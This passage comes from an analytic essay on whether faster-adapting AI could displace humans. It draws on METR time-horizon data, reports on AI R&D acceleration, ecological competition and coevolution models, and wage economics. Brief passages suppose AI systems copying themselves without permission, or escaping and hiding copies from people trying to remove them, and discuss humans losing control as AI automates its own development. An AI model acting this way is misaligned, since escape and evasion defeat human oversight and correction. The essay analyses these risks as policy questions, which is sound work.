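Some doublings of the time horizon also require a larger gain in ability than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the earlier growth in horizons, but it does not explain the recent progress of the best current models, whose horizons are already well past 30 minutes.

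A more serious limit is the choice of tasks. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and works best when a computer can check for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

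METR's update includes some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff judged none of these designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgment is improving, and METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But nobody has a doubling time for this improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

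Results from ordinary work inside AI companies are also less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' scores on a general capability index to estimate their METR horizons, meaning the length of task they should complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend.

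A few months of data from one company cannot establish a long-run rate, and, as Naam discusses, some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible. Still, these tasks are closer to the work that employers would have to hand over before people lost their economic roles. METR's 3.6-month figure is good evidence that AI is improving very fast on software tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about how quickly it is becoming able to run a company or a ministry.

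### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI systems are already improving quickly at tasks whose results can be checked, and they could improve even faster if AI takes over the work of improving AI. The evidence on this from the leading companies conflicts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and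 organisational investment.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress as much as it speeds up coding, because researchers must still choose what to try, wait for training runs and decide what the results mean. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, but the two statements can also both be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while total progress continues at its old pace, for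 example because further gains are getting harder to find. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a trend in measurements.

METR studied Anthropic with unusual access to internal information and found evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as capabilities recently advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

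The companies may differ, or they may measure differently. Either way, AI does not need to improve itself to adapt quickly, because steady progress at the present rate is already fast. Self-improvement has more effect on who controls that rate. If most of the work still needs people, they can slow progress by stopping work, but slowing it becomes harder as AI takes over more of the steps.

### Who is doing the adapting

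METR's trend compares different models released at different times, so it does not show a single model getting better. Developers usually fix a model's weights when they release it, so the model does not learn from its users the way an apprentice learns from customers. It can use information it encounters during a task, and the software around it can save notes for later sessions. An agent can therefore become more useful to one customer without retraining, but its notes do not automatically reach other customers' copies. METR's doubling time does not measure this kind of learning.

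The developer does most of the adapting. A company notices where its last model failed, collects data, buys more chips and trains a better model. Successive models improve, but part of the adaptation takes place in the company's staff, budget and methods. When Google DeepMind credits a good result to computing power and organisational investment, it is partly describing the success of a human organisation.

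Comparing fast AI with slow humans partly means comparing a few well-funded companies with everybody else. If most people lose control over the future because they cannot keep up, they may lose it first to the companies that own the AI systems and only later, if at all, to the systems themselves. As long as AI depends on developers for its improvement, governments can also slow its adaptation by restricting what those developers do, an option they don't have with a virus that reproduces quickly.

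### Choosing the human comparator

The most dramatic comparison is between human generations and model generations. If a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and a new model generation arrives every three to twelve months, 25 to 120 model generations pass during one human generation. This ratio would be decisive if people could respond to AI only through changes in their genes, but they also inherit habits, tools and institutions, which they can change within a single lifetime. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people also learn and search. A company that tries three ways of using a new tool and keeps the best is doing agent-directed search, even if slowly.

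The relevant human process depends on the kind of displacement. Workers keep their economic roles by learning new skills or moving to new jobs, so training times and hiring matter. Citizens keep control through laws, courts and elections. The table uses typical or assumed lengths for several human processes and the same range of three to twelve months for a model generation:

| Human process | Assumed length | Model generations | Doublings at METR's rate |
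|---|---|---|---|
| A company's annual budget | 1 year | 1 to 4 | 3.3 |
| Passing a major law | 3 years | 3 to 12 | 10 |
| A university degree | 4 years | 4 to 16 | 13 |
| A biological generation | 25 to 30 years | 25 to 120 | 83 to 100 |

The last row also shows that the METR trend cannot be extended far. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would exceed the age of the universe in less than 13 years. The trend must end, or the measure must stop making sense, well before one human generation has passed, so it is useful for comparisons over a few years at most.

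Even a law that takes three years to draft and bring into force could be badly outdated by the time it takes effect. Suppose drafting begins when the best models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person one hour. If the trend holds, that task length will double ten times before the law takes effect, reaching 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Rules written for an assistant that needs checking every hour would then apply to systems that can carry out long projects. Starting from today's 27 hours, ten doublings would bring the task length to about 14 working years.

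Legislators can change a law while they are writing it. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. After ChatGPT appeared halfway through, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models. Governments can also act much faster in an emergency. The United States enacted the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001. That is less than half the time in which, by METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles. Laws passed quickly can be bad, but no biological limit makes legislation take three years.

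A law can also leave the details to a regulator that updates them every few months, or set a rule that does not depend on capability. For example, a ban on releasing AI systems that copy themselves without permission would still apply as the systems improved, though it might become harder to enforce. Legislatures therefore need a way to detect important changes and respond before the damage becomes irreversible, not a new law for every model. The time they take to pass a law is not enough to show whether they can do this.

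### What sets the pace of AI's effects

People also don't have to respond to a capability as soon as it appears, because it may take years to have much effect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

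A hospital, for example, may have to test a model on its own records, change what its doctors do and settle who is liable for mistakes before it lets the model diagnose patients. A better model next month does not make these steps ten times faster. If most employers are like this, people will lose economic roles only as fast as organisations reorganise work, and workers will have more time to adjust than a 3.6-month doubling suggests.

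However, some organisations can avoid these delays. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. If METR is right about Anthropic, this has already made capabilities improve faster. New companies can also organise their work around AI from the start. An old accounting firm may need ten years to change its habits, but if a new competitor takes its clients in two, its slowness will not have protected its employees.

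The strength of this reply depends on the industry. A new hospital faces the same licensing and liability rules as an old one, but a new software company faces few such rules. Displacement from jobs should therefore be quickest where new firms can enter easily and customers can judge the results, and much slower where the law requires a person to be responsible.

Slow institutions can both protect and weaken political control. A ministry that takes years to adopt AI keeps people in its decisions for longer, which protects human control inside the ministry. But if it takes equally long to understand what AI companies are doing, it will be poor at controlling them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and regard societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Governments would have to speed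 up their monitoring and emergency response without rushing to hand their decisions to AI.

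## When competition theory predicts exclusion of the slower adapter

Faster adaptation by one side harms the other only if the two affect each other. They may draw on the same limited resources, or one may change the conditions in which the other lives. Ecologists have worked out when each of these would drive a population extinct. Economists have similarly described when competition from machines would push wages below what a person needs to live. Speed matters in all of these theories, but often less directly than people assume when they claim that AI will displace humans because it adapts faster.

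### Complete competitors

The competitive exclusion principle is the result closest to "the faster adapter wins." Hardin states it in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and have the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually drive the other extinct. Many ecologists credit the principle to Georgii Gause, who tested it on protozoa in the 1930s. Hardin objects that Gause never stated it clearly, and that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had done so by 1904.

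Hardin imagines a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has everything. If they start with equal sums, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 per cent of the money. With rates of 2 and 20 per cent, it would take 28 years. So between complete competitors, any lasting difference in growth rate leads to exclusion, and a bigger difference brings it sooner.

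The bank's interest rates never change, but real populations grow more slowly as food runs short. The one that grows fastest on plentiful food may not grow fastest on scarce food. Populations also rarely need exactly the same things. Hardin concedes that observation alone could not refute the principle, because an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will look for a difference that explains it. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* a few months later, warned that such a maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. People and AI systems share only some needs, so predicting what happens to them requires a theory of partial competitors.

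### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The standard theory is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Call the slow adapter population 1 and the fast adapter population 2:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ [1 − (*N*₁ + *α*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁]

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ [1 − (*N*₂ + *α*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂]

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and d*N*/d*t* is how fast each size changes over time, *t*.
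- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the intrinsic growth rates, or how fast each population grows per member when there is no crowding.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the carrying capacities, or the numbers that the environment can support when the rival is absent.
- *α*₁₂ is the overlap coefficient for the slow population. It compares the harm done by one extra rival with the harm done by one extra member of the slow population itself. If it is 0.2, five rivals use up as much of what the slow population needs as one of its own members does. *α*₂₁ is the same figure for the fast population.

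Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, derive the condition for coexistence by asking whether each population can recover when it is rare. Suppose the fast population has the place to itself and has settled at *K*₂. A few members of the slow population arrive, so few that they do not crowd each other. Their growth per member is

*r*₁(1 − *α*₁₂*K*₂/*K*₁)

Since *r*₁ is positive, it affects how quickly they increase or die out, but not which of the two happens. They increase if *K*₁ is greater than *α*₁₂*K*₂. By the same reasoning, the fast population recovers from rarity if *K*₂ is greater than *α*₂₁*K*₁. Both persist if both conditions hold:

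*α*₁₂ < *K*₁/*K*₂ < 1/*α*₂₁

The intrinsic growth rates do not affect the final population sizes. A population that multiplies a thousand times faster than its rival will fill its share of the environment sooner, but it will not end up any larger than if it had multiplied slowly.

Some versions of the condition, including the one Cui and colleagues use, do contain growth rates. These versions measure crowding by how much each extra member slows growth, and the carrying capacity is the intrinsic growth rate divided by that figure. Faster growth then helps a population by raising its carrying capacity. If the carrying capacities and overlaps stay the same, changing the growth rates does not affect whether the two populations can coexist.

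Growth rates can matter when each population harms the other more than it harms itself. Neither can invade once the other is established, so the winner depends on the starting numbers and on which population fills the space first. This may apply to the flour beetles that Thomas Park kept in closed containers for more than a decade. According to Hardin, one species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied. Growing fast may therefore be enough to win where early occupation is hard to reverse, as it can be with land.

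### A slow population with an improving rival

Adaptation speed usually enters the equations through the carrying capacity. A population that keeps finding new food or new places to live raises the number that the environment can support. Suppose the slow population's carrying capacity stays at 100 while its rival's rises from 100 to 400, and that both overlap coefficients have the same value, *α*. If the two coexist, the slow population settles at

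*N*₁ = (*K*₁ − *αK*₂)/(1 − *α*²)

| Rival's carrying capacity | Slow population, overlap 0.2 | Slow population, overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 67 |
| 200 | 63 | 0 |
| 300 | 42 | 0 |
| 400 | 21 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

With an overlap of 0.2, the slow population is displaced in the sense that it declines in numbers, from about 83 to about 21, but it persists. With an overlap of 0.5, it dies out once the rival's carrying capacity passes 200. The rival improves by the same amount in both cases, so the difference between decline and extinction comes entirely from the overlap.

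Low overlap delays exclusion but does not prevent it if the rival's carrying capacity, *K*₂, grows without limit. Exclusion happens when *K*₂ reaches *K*₁/*α*, which is finite for any fixed overlap *α* above zero. An overlap of 0.01 raises this threshold to 10,000, but a rival whose carrying capacity starts at 100 and doubles every year reaches it in less than seven years. For the slow population to survive indefinitely, its overlap would have to fall at least as fast as the rival's carrying capacity rose.

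A faster adapter can exclude a slower one, depending on how it improves. Cui and colleagues show that in a model with explicit resources, the overlap coefficient reflects how much each member of one population uses of the resources the other needs. If a new AI system uses half as much electricity as the old one, the same supply can run twice as many copies (*K*₂ doubles), but each copy takes half as much away from people (*α*₁₂ halves), so people are no worse off. They lose out if the owners of AI systems respond by buying more electricity and the supply does not grow to match. Counting AI systems is therefore a poor way to measure the threat, and tracking their total use of the resources people need would be better.

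The example also assumes that the slow population does not adapt at all. If its carrying capacity doubled from 100 to 200 while its rival's quadrupled to 400, then with an overlap of 0.2 it would grow by half, from 83 members to 125, while losing share to its rival. People who use AI to farm, build and treat disease more effectively could be in this position for some time.

### Niche differences and competitive advantages

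In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Peter Chesson divides the mechanisms that help species coexist into two kinds. Equalising mechanisms reduce the difference in average fitness between species. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its rivals, for example because the species eat different food. In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) point out that "fitness" already has another meaning in evolutionary biology, so they call the fitness difference a competitive advantage.

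For two populations that follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, the niche overlap is *ρ* = √(*α*₁₂*α*₂₁). The slow population's competitive advantage relative to its rival is *f*₁/*f*₂ = (*K*₁/*K*₂)√(*α*₂₁/*α*₁₂), and they coexist if

*ρ* < *f*₁/*f*₂ < 1/*ρ*

With an overlap of 0.5, the stronger competitor can be up to twice as strong as the weaker one without excluding it. With an overlap of 0.2, it can be up to five times as strong. As *ρ* approaches 1, even a tiny advantage leads to exclusion, which is the case Hardin described.

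Chesson argues that coexistence requires some stabilising mechanism. Proposals for protecting people from faster AI differ in whether they provide one. Slowing AI down or making people more productive is equalising, meaning that it narrows the competitive gap. This can keep the gap small enough for coexistence if people and AI need partly different things, but if they needed exactly the same things it would only delay exclusion. Setting aside resources that AI cannot take is stabilising. Businesses use both methods. Hardin notes that a firm that fears losing to a stronger competitor may form a cartel with it, or sell a slightly different product and protect it with patents.

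Measured niche overlaps vary widely. Barabás and colleagues review experiments on phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in water, in which overlap ranged from 0.65 to 1.1. Almost all the species were competitively similar, with advantages below 1.3, but the overlaps were so high that only about half the species should have been able to coexist. In five North American grasslands, the average advantage was larger, at 1.5, but the average overlap was only 0.29, and the plants coexisted easily. The phytoplankton lived in a uniform laboratory vessel, which gave them little chance to specialise.

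These figures describe species at one point in time, but competitors can evolve. They might come to need different things, which would help them coexist. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence* reports the opposite in experiments with several species. Algae that had evolved alongside competitors differed more in competitive strength, and the already dominant species became more dominant. Ward and Collins (2022), in *Rapid evolution allows coexistence of highly divergent lineages within the same niche*, simulated marine microbes and found that rapid evolution can weaken exclusion, because a steady supply of inherited changes keeps many lineages nearly equal. But all the lineages in their model can evolve rapidly, so the result gives little reason to expect a slow population to coexist with a fast one.

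### What people and AI compete for

Nobody has measured an overlap coefficient for people and AI, and it would differ from one resource to another. An AI company that buys more computer chips does not directly threaten anyone's survival, though it may raise costs for hospitals and other users. Competition for electricity is more direct because people need it for heating, water and medical equipment, but using it at different times can reduce the overlap. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two bird species that compete for nest sites but coexist because one does best in wet seasons and the other in dry ones. Similarly, a data centre that trains models at night, when households use little power, competes with households less than one that runs in the early evening.

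Land is harder to share because a field of solar panels usually produces less food than a field of wheat. Building in deserts or offshore would keep the overlap low. But as the best empty sites filled up, developers would have more reason to bid for farmland, and the overlap would rise.

People also get most of what they need by buying it, so their access to energy and land depends on income and ownership. A law that reserves farmland for food reduces the overlap on that land to zero as long as someone enforces it, and a secure income lets people bid for what is not reserved. Bacteria in a flask have neither option, which is a reason for caution in applying the equations to people. But these protections depend on people keeping some political control, so losing it could raise the overlap later.

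The equations also assume that a population grows until crowding stops it. In many rich countries people have fewer children than they could easily feed, so a larger carrying capacity would not necessarily mean more people. The model is probably more useful for thinking about the share of resources people can secure than for predicting births.

### When conditions change too fast

A fast adapter can also displace a slow one by changing the environment they share, even if they don't compete for food. In the 1990s, the biologists Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger worked out how far a population can lag behind a steadily changing environment before it dies out.

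A simplified version of their model gives the answer. Suppose the best trait value moves by *k* units in each generation, and the population closes a share *c* of the gap. It settles about *k*/*c* units behind. Let *g* be the population's growth per generation when it fits its environment perfectly, and let the lag reduce growth by *s* times the lag squared. The population shrinks if *s*(*k*/*c*)² is greater than *g*. The critical rate of environmental change, meaning the fastest sustained change it can survive, is therefore

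*k*₍crit₎ = *c*√(*g*/*s*)

For example, if *g* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.001, the population can survive a lag of up to 10 units. If it closes a tenth of the gap in each generation, it can keep up with a change of up to one unit per generation. When the change is half a unit per generation, the population lags by 5 units and still grows by 7.5 per cent per generation. When the change is one and a half units, it lags by 15 units and shrinks by 12.5 per cent per generation.

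Unlike the coexistence condition, this one includes the population's growth rate, because a population that can grow quickly can survive a poorer fit to its environment. It also includes the speed of adaptation directly, through *c*. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that in the full genetic model, the critical rate is proportional to genetic variation. The rate is highest when selection is fairly strong, because weak selection lets the population fall too far behind before it starts to catch up.

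Genetic evolution alone can keep up only with slow change. Kopp and Matuszewski judge that the maximum sustainable rate is often around or below a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, although large populations with plenty of genetic variation may manage more. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* also calculates a low limit, which agrees with field data. Adult men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a tenth of a standard deviation would be about 7 millimetres per generation. Populations can evolve faster for a while, but many individuals may die in the process. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85 per cent of the birds died.

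When the environment changes at a given rate per year, a species with longer generations must evolve more in each one to keep up, as Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) note in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*. But individuals can also adjust during their lives, which biologists call plasticity. In the model by Chevin and colleagues, if plasticity covers 90 per cent of the change, evolution has to supply only the rest, and the population can survive change ten times as fast. This assumes that adjusting does not reduce survival or reproduction, and it works only if individuals can predict the change. Great tits in the Netherlands time their egg-laying by spring temperatures so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study which found that, even with this flexibility, mild climate change would bring one population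 close to the fastest rate of change it could sustain.

After a single sudden change, a population may shrink at first but survive if it adapts before its numbers reach zero. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. It is possible only if the population starts out large enough and the change is not too great. Under continuous change, a population that falls too far behind cannot recover this way because it keeps falling further behind. Every member then does badly, so selection cannot save the population by removing the least fit.

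People rely heavily on learned adjustments such as clothing, irrigation and air conditioning, so their critical rate is far higher than their genes alone would allow. If AI-run industry changed the climate or the landscape, people's survival would depend on whether they could rebuild farms and cities fast enough to keep up. Learning cannot remove some limits, such as the need for oxygen. Machines that gradually reshaped the world to suit themselves would drive people extinct if the changes crossed such a limit, or if they came faster than people could build protection against them. Speed matters more here than in competition for a fixed supply of food, and slowing the change could be enough to prevent extinction.

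### Comparative advantage and wages

Many economists doubt that people would lose their economic roles even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its rivals would.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade one repair for two reports, both end up with more than they could produce alone, so the person still has useful work to do.

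But the wage for that work can be very low. If renting the AI costs $50 an hour and it can make repairs for $2.50 each, nobody will pay a person who makes two repairs an hour more than $5 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $1 an hour, the most the person can earn is 10 cents an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs at both prices. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* puts it, "there is no iron law of economics" that guarantees enough jobs or sufficient pay, and the fall in horse numbers after the car arrived is a familiar warning.

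Whether 10 cents is enough to live on depends on prices, since AI would probably make many goods cheaper too. Matthew Barnett's 2025 analysis, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, therefore concentrates on things that investment cannot multiply, such as land. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett uses a standard production function:

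*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *C*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the combined labour of people and AGI, *C* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* is land. The exponents measure how much each input contributes, and they add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. If labour and capital both grow by the same factor while land stays fixed, the wage is divided by that factor raised to the power *c*.

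With an exponent of 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold increase halves them. If the exponent were 0.3, the thousandfold increase would cut wages by 87 per cent. Wages also fall faster if developers can multiply AGI faster than anyone can build the factories and railways it uses. Better technology raises wages, and doubling *A* would cancel a halving. Barnett therefore thinks wages may hold up or rise at first, but expects them to fall in the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

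In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence because people starve, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. If AGI can do the same work on less energy, it can keep expanding at wages too low for people to live on, and bid up the price of the land that grows people's food. This resembles competition for a single scarce resource in ecology, where the population that can persist on the least of it wins. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal estimates and are not derived from the model.

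The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He points out that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. That record is reassuring only if some tasks continue to need people, which Barnett's definition of AGI rules out. Scarce computing power is a stronger reason for optimism. If AI systems were so valuable in other uses that renting one cost $1,000 an hour, the repair worker in the example could earn up to $100. People would then benefit from AI's usefulness as long as demand for computing grew faster than supply.

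Customers may also want a person to do the work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector", where part of what people pay for is contact with another human. A robot may give a better massage or lesson and still not be an adequate substitute. In ecological terms, such preferences give people a niche of their own. Barnett accepts that they could keep wages up, as could regulation and distrust of AI in management and government. But the sector could support most people only if customers kept spending enough on it, and they would need an income from somewhere.

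Barnett also stresses that low wages need not mean poverty. People could live on dividends, government payments or charity, and an economy full of AGI could be rich enough to support everyone well. But they might lose this wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they could no longer support themselves by selling their labour.

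## Coevolution models with one fast and one slow partner

In coevolution, two lineages each change the selection pressure on the other. When a parasite gets past a common immune defence, hosts with a different defence gain an advantage, and once those hosts are common, parasites that can get past the new defence have the advantage. In the competition models, a rival's improvement leaves the slow population with less food or land, but the slow population doesn't affect how the rival evolves. Faster evolution helps in contests like the one between host and parasite, where each side gains what the other loses. But when both sides benefit from the relationship, the slower one can end up with the larger share of the benefit.

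### The Red Queen effect

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that biologists had mostly pictured evolution as adaptation to climate and terrain, which slows as a species nears the best fit. Van Valen pointed out that a species' enemies are also part of its environment, and they evolve too. A species therefore has to keep adapting just to do as well as before, like Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

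The Red Queen effect is the claim that the faster-evolving side of a coevolving pair has an advantage. It is narrower than Van Valen's hypothesis, which holds that fitness stays constant on average and so does not favour the faster side. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the effect with a simple game. Hosts have one of two defences and parasites have one of two attacks, and each defence stops one attack but fails against the other. When one side is losing, a mutant with that side's other variant does better and takes over, which puts the opposing side behind. Each side stays behind only until the right mutant appears and spreads. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, the paper's formula implies that a side whose mutants arrive ten times as often as the other's is ahead about ten elevenths of the time.

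Shorter generations, more frequent mutation, a larger population and stronger selection all help in this game. Selection is stronger on the side with more to lose. Biologists call this the life–dinner principle, because a rabbit that runs too slowly loses its life, while a fox that runs too slowly loses only its dinner. A population with more at stake can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage of long generations.

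One side can be ahead most of the time without displacing the other. Veller and colleagues keep both population sizes fixed, so neither can decline or go extinct. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, an arms race can drive one species extinct or settle into a stable balance. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled three interacting species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

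If AI systems escaped and people tried to remove them, the contest would be antagonistic, because every copy that stayed hidden would be a failure for the defenders. Faster adaptation would therefore be an advantage. Most present relations between people and AI are not antagonistic, because a system's users and makers usually both gain something.

### Why a slow partner can get the better deal

A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) asked how the partners come to divide the benefits, and concluded that the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share. This advantage is called the Red King effect.

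Suppose two species share a job, such as guarding a nest. If at least one partner does it, both receive a benefit worth 2. The job costs 1, which the partners split if both help. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, use these values to restate Bergstrom and Lachmann's game. An individual's payoff is:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
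| Individual is generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Individual is selfish | 2 | 0 |

Being selfish is better if more than two thirds of the other species is generous. Otherwise being generous is better, because the job is too likely to go undone. Evolution leads to one of two equilibria, in which one species does all the work and the other does none. Neither species can then gain by changing. If the working species stopped, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0 because the job would be left undone.

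Which species ends up doing the work depends on how common generosity is in each at the start and how fast each changes. If generous individuals are rare in both species, generosity is the better strategy in both, but it spreads sooner in the fast species. Once more than two thirds of the fast species is generous, selfishness becomes the better strategy in the slow species, which can then benefit from its partner's work. If nearly all individuals in both species start out generous, the fast species turns selfish first and the slow one has to do the work.

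The slow species does better overall because more starting points lead to the outcome that favors it. If it evolves so slowly that it barely changes while the fast species adjusts, it gets the better deal whenever fewer than two thirds of its members start out generous, which is true of two thirds of all starting points. If both species evolved at the same speed, each would get the better deal from half of the starting points.

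Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied. A shop assistant with no authority to lower prices can bargain better than the owner, because customers learn that asking for a discount is pointless. In the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom applies this to ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary secretion. When some ants evolve to look for better food elsewhere, caterpillars that offer more do better. If the ants stay, they evolve to accept less. The outcome depends on how long each side can hold out, and "species that evolve fast give in more to pressure".

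The companion journal paper, also called *The Red King Effect*, reports that population structure increases the slow side's advantage. But Bergstrom does not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution as such. Even if slower change would benefit a whole species, a faster-changing lineage within it may outcompete the others. Veller and colleagues suggest that slowness could be a public good, something that helps everyone in a population but that individuals have no incentive to provide. For example, a company may gain by adopting AI before its rivals, even if the companies could all have got better terms by waiting together.

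### A slow host that gives as little as possible

In the nest game, neither species can reward or punish a particular partner. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) adds that ability and finds a far more unequal result. Its aim was to explain why many endosymbionts (organisms that live inside another organism) seem to gain so little. For example, the bacteria that supply nitrogen to peas and beans multiply well in soil, but most hardly reproduce once inside the plant's roots.

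In their model, a symbiont gives an amount of help *s* and its host gives an amount *h*, each between 0 and 1. Each unit of help costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver:

symbiont's payoff = *bh* − *cs*

host's payoff = *bs* − *ch*

The two sides face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would get the highest payoff by accepting help and giving none, but if both did so, both would get zero. The host can change the symbiont's incentives by giving help in proportion to what it receives. Let *q* be the help that a fully cooperative symbiont gets, so that *h* = *qs*. The symbiont's payoff is then (*bq* − *c*)*s*. If *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, giving more help raises this payoff, so symbionts evolve to help fully. If *q* is smaller, they evolve to give nothing.

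With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the threshold is a quarter:

| Host's help to a fully cooperative symbiont | Symbiont's help | Host earns | Symbiont earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Just over 0.25 | Full | Almost 3.75 | Just over 0 |
| 0.5 | Full | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Full | 3 | 3 |

The last row is tit-for-tat, in which the host matches whatever the symbiont does. Tit-for-tat is a famous solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma within a single species, but here a host does better by giving less, as long as it stays above the threshold. Frean and Abraham call a host just above the threshold a miser. Symbionts evolve fast enough to adapt fully to each host before hosts compete with one another, so selection among hosts acts on what each reward rule eventually produces. It favors the rule that gives symbionts the least while still getting them to cooperate.

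Frean and Abraham tested this in a simulation of 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. All started with random strategies, and symbionts could adjust how much they helped according to how much their host helped. Symbionts competed with others in the same host and went through 25 generations for every round of host replacement. Each new host began with random symbionts, so it had to obtain their cooperation from scratch. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff settled at less than a tenth of the hosts'. Most symbionts ended up helping almost unconditionally. When a mutation made a host help too little, its symbionts stopped helping and selection eliminated the host.

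The result depends on hosts treating each symbiont separately. When hosts responded only to the average help they received, all the symbionts in a host got the same reward. Those that gave less therefore always did better than their neighbours, and cooperation soon collapsed on both sides.

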